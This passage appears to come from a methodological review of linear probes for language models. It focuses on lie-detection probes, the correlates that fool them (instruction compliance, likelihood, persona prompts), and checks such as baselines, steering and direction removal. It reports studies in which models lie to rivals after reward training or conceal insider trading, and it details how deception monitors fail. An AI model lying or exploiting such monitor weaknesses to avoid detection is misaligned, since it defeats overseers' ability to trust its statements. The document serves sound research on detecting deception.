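The two instruction probes are trained only on true scientific facts, and the researchers drop the last five tokens of each statement. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, the probe gets only "The blue whale is the", which states nothing yet, so it learns to separate the two instructions rather than lies from truths. In the "Did you lie?" data, the instruction, the falsehood and the model's knowledge of the falsehood all occur together. Since lying was among the weakest features in the August experiments, a probe may track the instruction instead. The chat statements come with no instruction to lie, but a false reply to "Please state a fact" also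 disobeys the user. Each of the last two probes uses a single pair of answers, so its direction includes whatever separates "yes" from "no" in that context. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reversed the sign of theirs because it worked better that way.

### False claims in character

Von Klinski and colleagues tested these probes on false claims that models make while playing a role. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and asked each one roughly 100 questions on which the persona's beliefs contradict the facts. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. The final set has 1,486 questions, with one correct and one in-character answer from each of three models, for a total of 8,916 responses.

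A lie here means a statement that contradicts what the model says as the default assistant. By this definition, a model prompted to play a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user who reads the claim is misinformed whether or not the prompt asked for it.

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. In the first, each answer stays with the system prompt that produced it, so a probe can classify every answer by detecting a persona in the prompt. In the second, both answers follow the same persona prompt, so the prompt can't predict the label. But the false answer is now more likely and fits the instruction better, so a probe that follows likelihood or compliance should rank the two answers in the wrong order.

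Three further datasets set truth directly against one suspected correlate:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which false answers earn points, and nearly all the earlier answers shown are false. The false answer is then about 80 times as likely as the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
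- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

| Probe | Persona, own prompts | Persona, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
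|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
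| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes look like decent lie detectors with their own prompts. When both answers follow the same persona prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe drops from 0.901 to 0.328 and one of the instruction probes drops from 0.862 to 0.438. Unfamiliar text is not the main reason for the drop, because the "Did you lie?" probe scores 0.991 when both answers follow the ordinary assistant prompt, even though one of them is again text the model did not write in that context.

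Compliance was the most damaging correlate. Every earlier probe ranked the correctly formatted wrong answers as more honest, except the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, which gave reversed rankings on two of the other tests. This test may not isolate compliance completely, because a model told to use square brackets will probably also assign "[11]" a higher probability than "(13)". But likelihood can't fully explain the "Did you lie?" probe's result, because that probe scored 1.000 on the likelihood test.

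As with negation, the same training data can give different results in another model. The DolusChat probe scored 0.989 for compliance on Gemma 3 27B but 0.032 on Llama. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three correlate tests with scores of at least 0.990, but scored only 0.171 when both persona answers had the same prompt. von Klinski and colleagues infer that other correlates remain to be found. One possibility is that the model answers "Did you lie?" in character. A model playing a convinced flat-earther would then have to answer yes after calling the Earth a globe.

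### The training data that fared best

Of the earlier training sets, DolusChat did best on the persona answers. With the same prompt for both, it scored 0.901 on Llama, 0.934 on Gemma 3 and 0.955 on Gemma 4. It is the largest of the sets, with 129,776 responses, but its design is also an advantage because the truthful and deceptive answers follow the same prompt, so the prompt can't predict the label.

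The new probe in the last row uses a much simpler remedy. To the statements in chat, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction that forces a false answer. For example, the system prompt says to answer every question with "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The answer "Yes" is labelled honest even though it disobeys the system prompt, and the model gives it less than 1% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". In this part of the training data, the true answer is therefore neither the obedient one nor the likely one.

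The probe's perfect scores on the three correlate tests are weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the training data around those correlates. The persona answers are a better test, since the training data contain no personas. The probe's average AUROC on these answers was at least 0.900 for all three models. It did worst on fictional worlds. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.693 when both answers had the same prompt.

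The researchers also added their changes one at a time, which shows that the new questions account for only part of the improvement:

| Training data and token (Llama 3.3 70B) | Persona, same prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Statements, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in chat, end-of-turn token | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With the forced false answers added | 0.976 | 1.000 |

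Most of the gain on personas came from reading a different token, and the rest came from the forced false answers. Only the forced false answers removed the dependence on compliance. The probe in the second row still fails the compliance test almost completely, but a researcher who had only the persona results might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

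Compliance can also mislead researchers about what a model knows. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't indicate which bit the model reported.

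A researcher who wants a truth probe might train it on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. But in those conversations the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In conversations with rivals the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of A for the secret bit must have an AUROC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer.

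Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, a probe trained to detect the secret bit in conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the bit, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that training had removed it. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may only be detecting a copy of it.

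A probe trained on the shared labels doesn't have to follow the prescribed answer. Two other models in the study learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals.

### False statements that deceive nobody

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the opposite error, in which a probe flags harmless text. They ran two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes for Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction probe and the role-play probe, on text that has many signs of deception but in which nobody is being deceived. In some cases the model is openly sarcastic or plays "wrong answers only". In others it repeats a lie from the role-play data in a legitimate setting, such as an actor's rehearsal or a translation.

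| Text | Share flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |
| Alien visitor, paraphrase, translation | below 36% |

The probes treat recital and translation very differently, even though the two contain similar lies. The scoring method may partly explain this. Gupta and colleagues average the probe's score over the whole response, and in their examples the actor says only the line, while the translator adds a comment about tone and meaning. The Spanish wording could also matter. The alien may get a low score because it is often right, as in the published example, where it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

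Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intent to deceive. The false alarms at a fixed threshold support this, but they don't show whether real lies would score even higher or what the probes detect instead. A probe for false statements could produce the high rates for sarcasm and word games, but so could a probe for playful or fictional writing. Natarajan and colleagues cite an analysis by Levy, who thought that probes like Zou's mainly separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

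The two studies label medieval characters' false beliefs differently. Gupta and colleagues count a peasant's false beliefs as honest because the persona doesn't know any better, whereas von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's as lies because the model does know better. The role-play probe flags 96% of the peasant's claims, which counts as a failure in the first study, though similar behaviour would raise its score in the second. Neither labelling is wrong, because the right one depends on what the probe is meant to detect. It should flag both characters if it is meant to detect statements that the model takes to be false, but neither if it is meant to detect intent.

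### Lies without an instruction

It is easy to collect lies by instructing a model to lie, but the lies that matter most for safety are the ones it tells without being asked. A detector therefore has to work on lies that differ from its training data, and even a change of dataset can hurt its performance. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes to select responses for closer review.

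The probe's false-positive rate rose substantially, in some cases to impractical levels, when its training data and the responses came from different datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the training data must cover the kind of responses the probe will judge.

A more direct test of the instruction's role is to train probes on one kind of lie, spontaneous or instructed, and test them on the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception work almost perfectly on instructed deception, while transfer the other way is weaker. We would expect this if the instruction is a correlate, because a probe trained on instructed lies can rely on the instruction and then fail when it is absent. Training on spontaneous lies forces the probe to use another feature, which instructed lies may share. But the same pattern could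 arise if instructed lies are merely more blatant, and so easier for any lie probe to detect.

Some probes trained on instructions do detect lies that nobody requested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested theirs on scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading, and Jayabahu reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for these tests. The probe must have picked up something besides the literal instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to topics related to deception, which are common in a story about insider trading.

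The best way to exclude such topics is to compare lies and honest answers that look alike. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which argues that probes can catch deception that a model never puts into words, includes a test of this kind:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times, and keep the question only if the model gives the same answer every time.
2. Add a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer.
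3. Sample up to 16 answers to the same hinted prompt, to get one that keeps to the original answer and one that abandons it.
4. Discard responses that mention the answer key.

This yields 197 to 601 questions per model. The honest and deceptive answers share a prompt, so neither topic nor instruction can predict the label. A probe could still follow agreement with the hint if the hint always contradicts the model's original answer, because every deceptive response would then agree with the hint and every honest one would reject it. Hints that support the original answer would test for this, since agreeing with them is honest.

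The label may also be wrong, because a hint that changes the model's answer may have changed its belief too. Ten identical answers without the hint establish the model's original answer, but they don't show that the model still believes the new answer is false when it gives it.

### One probe or several

If lies are so varied, perhaps no single probe can detect them all. Natarajan and colleagues argue that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. They started from Goldowsky-Dill's instruction probe and wrote new pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, including one pair for each of 16 types of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies. They then tested the probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets:

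| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| The single best probe on validation data | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 types, chosen separately for each dataset | 0.797 |

Using a separate probe for each dataset gave a gain of 0.108, compared with 0.032 for a single probe. But the researchers chose each dataset's probe by its score on that same dataset, and the best of 16 probes tends to score well partly by luck. To check this, they split each dataset in half and chose the probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage is probably real. However, choosing probes this way requires labelled examples of the lies in question.

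In practice, an organisation would have to choose the probe from a description of the threat. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data for each type of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three types if the ranking were random, and it beat the original probe for 12. Naming the type in advance therefore helps, but not reliably. For several types, including evasion and forgery, many of the probes did well, which suggests that they share a signal. The scores from six of the 16 probes correlated with one another at 0.84 or higher.

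The study's explanation for these results is less convincing. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes capture the intent to deceive. But each fact appears under both instructions, so the facts largely cancel out of the probe's direction, as the tasks did in Noël's experiment with evaluation framings, and leave the difference between the two instructions. The choice of instructions would therefore matter far more than the choice of facts whether the probe detected an intent, a role or a few words in the prompt.

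Natarajan and colleagues give an example from the honesty benchmark MASK which suggests that role matters. A prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson and tells it to protect the company, but the model answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The original probe flags this answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies does not. They suggest that the original probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the compliance problem that von Klinski and colleagues found, and better training data might fix it without a separate probe for every type of lie.

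A single direction worked for von Klinski and colleagues across 15 very different personas, so variety in the setting does not by itself justify using several probes, but having several concepts to detect does. Someone who conceals a fault by choosing true statements has said nothing false, so a probe for falsehood should not flag the concealment, however good its training data. An organisation that worries about both concealment and false claims needs labelled examples of each, and it must decide before labelling them whether an actor's line counts as a lie.

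## Which checks expose a correlate and which miss it

Von Klinski and colleagues exposed most of the earlier lie detectors by testing them on answers in which truth and compliance differ. Some other common checks would have missed the problem. We can see what each check detects by applying it to the side-effect probe from the worked example, which scores texts along u + 4v. This probe mostly tracks the medical topic, so a check for correlates should expose it.

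### Random labels and selectivity

A probe can score well by memorising its training data. A probe for parts of speech, for example, might learn that "dog" is a noun and "slowly" an adverb without using any grammatical information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a *control task* to measure how much a probe can memorise:

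1. Draw a random part-of-speech tag for each word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might become an adverb.
2. Give the word this tag wherever it occurs, in both the training and the test sentences.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from that of the probe for the real tags. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

The random tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang ran this test on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

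| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear and non-linear probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the non-linear probe can also learn nearly all the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what the network has learned.

Selectivity also helped Hewitt and Liang compare layers. The linear probe was about as accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network that received the same word vectors (96.3%). But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and only 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network rely much more on recognising individual words. The control can hint at reliance on this one correlate because its random tags depend on word identity.

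Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels, does not show whether the probe relies on topic. Suppose the researcher assigns a random label to each leaflet and match report. The test labels are then unrelated to anything in the training set, so every probe scores about 50% on them. The probe that relies on topic has a selectivity of 99.998 − 50, or about 50 points, which is the maximum. The probe trained only on medical texts, which follows the concept alone, has a selectivity of 84.1 − 50 = 34.1 points. Selectivity therefore ranks the confounded probe above the clean one.

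Some researchers nevertheless read selectivity as a check for correlates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of how language models represent word meaning, uses selectivity as its main measure to control for confounds. But high selectivity, like a good result with Abdelwahab and colleagues' random labels, only makes memorisation unlikely and doesn't rule out any correlate.

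Randomly labelled texts still help find mistakes in the code. *Excess Separability* points out that if a probe beats chance on random labels, information has leaked between the training and test data, usually through how the activations were standardised or how the test folds were built.

A researcher could follow Hewitt and Liang's design more closely by assigning a random label to each topic instead of each text. A probe could then learn the labels whenever the activations encode the topics. Low selectivity would be a warning that the original probe may rely on topic, but it would show only that topic is easy to decode from the activations.

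### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If so, a probe should learn the task's random tags about equally well from any activations. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by comparing GPT-2 with a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a method without a separate classifier, in which they trained an artificial prefix to make GPT-2 output the tag.

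| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |

All three methods learned far fewer random tags from the copy with random weights than from the trained network, presumably because the trained network makes it easier to tell words apart. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

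The two controls also lead to opposite conclusions about the prefix. Its selectivity on the trained network is 19.8 points, the lowest of the three, which suggests that it mostly learns the task on its own. But on the copy with random weights, the prefix got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the prefix learns the least on its own.

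*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure at every stage of training in two Pythia language models. The paper attributes this to the control labels, which depend on word identity, something a linear probe can easily read from the activations. So neither low nor high selectivity shows whether the network has the property.

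### Baselines that use only the text

A text baseline, such as Noël's classifier on word counts, directly tests whether visible differences between the classes could explain a probe's score. For the side-effect data, word counts would separate leaflets from match reports almost perfectly, so the probe's score of 99.998% would not be evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which describes probes for ten emotions, illustrates the difference between comparing a probe with shuffled labels and comparing it with simple baselines. The best probe was 63.6% accurate. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance, so the probe passed that control by 53 points. But a classifier on weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the network's initial token embeddings reached 54.5%. The best probe beat both of these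 vocabulary baselines by only about nine points, and that margin may still come from a subtler correlate.

*Excess Separability* builds a stronger baseline for probes that try to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It combines four kinds of information:

- the average of the token embeddings, before the network has used any context
- counts of strings of three to five characters
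- six simple measures, such as length and the share of digits
- how predictable the text is to another language model that has not trained on it

The same kind of linear classifier then uses all four at once. The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

| Texts seen in training and texts not seen | How the two sets differ | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, passages from Wikipedia | publication date | 0.855–0.856 |
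| The Pile, a large text collection | the collection's own training and validation split | 0.490–0.521 |
| PIQA, a reasoning benchmark | random assignment | 0.508–0.515 |

On WikiMIA, a classifier that never uses the model can tell the two sets apart, because older and newer articles differ in topic and style. High probe accuracy on this dataset is therefore not evidence that the model remembers the passages, and the study's procedure returns no verdict. On the two well-matched datasets, where that classifier is near chance, the study found no reliable sign that the models recognised texts they had seen.

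An earlier activation probe by Liu and colleagues shows the same pattern. It had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA but only 0.540 and 0.519 on two benchmarks whose seen and unseen questions came from the same dataset. The model was trained on the seen questions only once or twice, though, so it may have memorized them poorly.

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from the probe's can overstate the network's contribution, because adding features to a baseline can make it less accurate. *Excess Separability* tested this subtraction on simulated data in which the model retained no information. The test gave a false positive 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 input features and 98.8% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit to a few hundred texts, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the probe's apparent advantage grew.

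The study's alternative is to test how the probe's accuracy changes across layers. If A₁ and A₃ are the accuracies at two layers and B is the baseline, then

(A₃ − B) − (A₁ − B) = A₃ − A₁

so the baseline cancels. But surface differences can also be easier to read at some layers than others. To estimate this effect, the study splits texts that the model has not seen into two groups that differ on the surface, and subtracts the probe's layer-by-layer accuracy on them. On PIQA, this correction turned out to vary more from one random split to another than the null distribution it was compared with. Accounting for that variation changed the study's only significant result from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745.

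Matching the texts until the baseline is near chance is safer than correcting for a high baseline afterwards. If matching is impossible, the researcher can at least compare the probe with the best of several baselines. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this, and counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe outperforms every baseline.

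A probe must beat simple baselines, such as word-count classifiers, to show that it uses information they can't capture, but beating them doesn't identify that information. A network may encode a text's genre better than any word-count classifier can, so a probe may beat every baseline by using genre. A probe can also use the right feature and still not beat the baselines. For example, word counts can detect Spanish perfectly, so a probe for Spanish couldn't outperform them.

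### New texts for the same probe

Hard negatives expose a probe that detects the topic, as the other medical texts did in the worked example. Researchers should report a probe's errors at the original threshold as well as its AUROC. The number of hard negatives also matters, because a probe that flags none of 50 could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 6%.

It is important to test the original probe on the hard texts before training a new one, because the two results answer different questions. The original probe's score shows what that probe relies on, while the new probe's score shows what the activations contain. The worked example gives these AUROCs for side effects within medicine:

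| What the network encodes | Original probe | New probe trained on medical texts |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects and topic | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Topic only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Schwarz tested both the original probe, which scored 0.63, and a new one, which scored 0.92. A researcher who reported only the first score might wrongly conclude that the network barely encodes side effects, and with only the second, they could miss that the original probe was useless for this purpose. When both kinds of probe fail, the network may lack the feature or encode it non-linearly, or the researcher may have too few examples.

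Another data check is to test on a source or category left out of training, as Fomin did with datasets of malicious prompts. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does this with probes that detect errors. Its clean and corrupted examples use the same problems, but the corrupted value can still reveal the label through its digits, units, size or length, so the study trains probes on all types of error except one and tests them on the type left out. This exposes any cue that occurs only in certain types of error, but not one that all corrupted examples share.

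The side-effect probe has the same limitation. Suppose the researcher trains it on leaflets and match reports, then tests it on case reports and recipes. Both test sources are new, but the positives are still medical and the negatives are not, so the probe scores almost perfectly. To expose topic as the correlate, the new source has to contain both classes within one topic, as posts from a health forum might. More generally, a held-out source can reveal only correlates that relate differently to the label there.

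### Properties the network does not need

Even a probe that passes all these tests and follows the right feature doesn't show that the network uses that feature. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task, and others on an equally large set with mixed tenses.

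Ravichander and colleagues then probed both kinds of network for tense. In one architecture, the probes were 82.8% accurate on the networks that had trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on the others. Probes for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural gave similar results. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. This was still above the 50% expected from guessing, and the probes still detected tense about equally well whether or not it could help with the task.

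In a simpler experiment, they trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. These probes were small neural networks, but even with a linear probe, researchers would have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses what the probe detects.

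### Steering along the direction

Nayan and colleagues compared steering along their probe's direction with adding a random vector of the same size. The topic-reading probe passes this test. Adding its difference of means to the average match report gives

(−u − 4v) + (2u + 8v) = u + 4v

which is the average leaflet. Both the concept and the topic have changed completely, so the model might start to write about side effects only because it is now writing about medicine. With 4,000 dimensions, a random direction of the same length would typically move the activation by only about 0.13 along u, compared with 2 for the probe's direction. The random control would therefore have no effect, and the researcher might conclude that the probe had found the concept.

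A better control is to add the direction of the suspected correlate, which here is topic, in the same amount as the probe's direction. The researcher can estimate the topic direction from medical and non-medical texts that don't mention side effects. If adding it produces as many mentions of side effects as adding the probe's direction does, topic is enough to explain the result.

### Removing the direction

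Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, not that the network ordinarily relies on it. To test reliance, researchers remove the direction from every activation and see whether the behaviour changes. In 2026, an independent researcher applied this as a necessity check to probes for refusal and sycophancy in several language models. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and all of them could steer it, but removing them had inconsistent effects:

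- In Llama-3, removing either the difference-of-means or the logistic-regression direction reduced refusals. For sycophancy, only the difference of means worked.
- In Gemma-2, removing the difference of means for refusal slightly increased refusals, by 3 percentage points. Removing the logistic-regression direction reduced them.

The researcher suspected that the difference of means in Gemma-2 contained a correlate such as formality or sentence length. To remove it, they projected out the direction along which activations varied most within the classes, then recalculated the difference of means. Removing this new direction reduced refusals by 17 percentage points. They therefore propose comparing the old and new directions before using a probe to control behaviour. If the cosine similarity between the two is below 0.80, they recommend using the new direction, then checking that removing it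 changes the behaviour significantly.

This comparison would not expose the topic-reading probe. The topic is completely confounded with the label, so projecting out variation within the classes leaves the topic untouched, as with the covariance correction in the worked example. The old and new directions would be almost identical, and the procedure would classify the probe as free of confounds. The researcher also evaluated the 0.80 threshold on the same data used to set it.

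Removing one direction may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a network stores the same value y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The deletion also doesn't show whether the network needs y, because the behaviour may survive if the network can use the second copy, or collapse if it needs the first.

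Jiang removed one direction from small networks trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, then trained a new probe. Its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then used *iterative nullspace projection*, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, until no linear probe beat chance or the procedure reached a limit on the number of directions. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one of the models, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%.

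A safety probe can therefore fail a necessity check even when the model uses the concept. Training a new probe after the removal takes little compute and helps show whether any information about the concept remains.

### Why removal damages the correlate

Iterative removal has a problem of its own when the probe mixes the concept with a correlate. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first step then damages the correlate, and that later steps cannot repair it. The side-effect model shows how this happens. Removing u + 4v changes the average activations as follows, with the coordinate along u first and the coordinate along v second:

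| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet that lists nausea | (1, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Instructions for a broken wrist | (−1, 4) | (−1.88, 0.47) |
| Memoir passage on a pill that caused dry mouth | (1, −4) | (1.88, −0.47) |
| Match report | (−1, −4) | (0, 0) |

The removal has destroyed most of the topic information and left the concept clearly visible in the other two texts. The researcher still seems to have removed side effects successfully, because leaflets and match reports now have the same average, so no new probe can separate them.

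Suppose the network recognises medical texts using only v. Its accuracy on leaflets and match reports would fall from nearly 100% to 50%, although it never used side effects. The remaining topic coordinate is 4(t − c)/17, which depends on the side effect as much as on the topic, so a classifier that uses v would start to depend on the concept the researcher was trying to remove.

Kumar and colleagues found both effects in experiments. They began with classifiers that did not use the concept, which they obtained by training only on examples where the concept had a single value. A correct removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. They then used iterative nullspace projection to remove the concept, with datasets in which the concept and the task label agreed in 50% to 99% of examples:

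| Classifier's task | Concept removed | Accuracy after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain a number word? | sentence length | about 50% at every level of agreement |
| Do two sentences contradict each other? | negation words | guessing, except at 50% agreement |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | author's gender | below 60%, except at 50% agreement |
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | author's race | below 60%, except at 50% agreement |

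In the number-word task, accuracy fell faster when the concept and task labels agreed more often. Stopping early did not solve the problem. At 80% agreement, changing a sentence's length already shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy began to drop, so the removal had made a clean classifier depend on the concept. However, the classifier also collapsed when the concept and task were uncorrelated, so removing too many directions can destroy task accuracy even without confounding.

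These results weaken *amnesic probing*, the method Elazar and colleagues used in their deletion experiments. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that if a network uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the network worse at the task. Researchers often reverse the argument and conclude from a drop in performance that the network used the property. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers got worse after the removal even though they hadn't used the property. Unchanged accuracy is better evidence that a network didn't use the property, provided that no new probe can recover the property.

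More precise removal methods solve only part of the problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that iterative nullspace projection makes random changes to the activations, and that mean projection and LEACE remove the target information more selectively. But mean projection removes the difference between the class averages. For the side-effect data, that difference is 2u + 8v, so removing it would cause the same damage shown in the table of activations.

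The probe trained only on medical texts has the direction 2u. Removing that direction leaves every topic coordinate at 4 or −4, so the classifier for medical texts works as before.

### A procedure in order of cost

A researcher can start with the checks that need no new data and stop when the results support the intended claim. The first five steps are enough for a probe that only has to flag inputs. The last two matter when the claim is about how the network works.

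1. **Shuffle the labels and retrain.** If accuracy on held-out texts falls to chance, the researcher can claim that the labels are predictable from the activations, at least for texts like those in the dataset.
2. **Train several classifiers on the text alone.** If the probe clearly beats the best of them, the activations make some information easier to use than those classifiers could. If a text classifier does as well as the probe, the score supports no claim about what the network has computed.
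3. **Test the unchanged probe on hard negatives, and on positives without the usual correlates.** Keep the original threshold and report the errors for each group. Good results support the claim that the probe does not depend heavily on the correlates tested.
4. **If the probe fails, train a new one on some of the hard examples and test it on the rest.** Success shows that the activations contain a usable difference between these closely matched classes. The new probe then has to go through the earlier steps itself, because its training data may contain new correlates.
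5. **Test on a source absent from training that contains both classes.** For a suspected correlate such as format, include all four combinations of concept and correlate. A probe that still works follows something that predicts the concept across sources, and the researcher can recommend it for similar inputs.
6. **Steer with the probe's direction, random directions and the correlate's direction.** If the probe's direction has the predicted effect and the other two do not, the researcher can claim that it influences the behaviour in a way that the tested correlate does not explain.
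7. **Remove the concept using a probe trained with the correlate held constant.** Train a new probe to confirm that the information is gone, remove equally many random directions for comparison, and check that the network can still perform a task that depends on the correlate. If the behaviour changes only when the concept's directions are removed, the researcher can claim that the network relies on the information in those directions.
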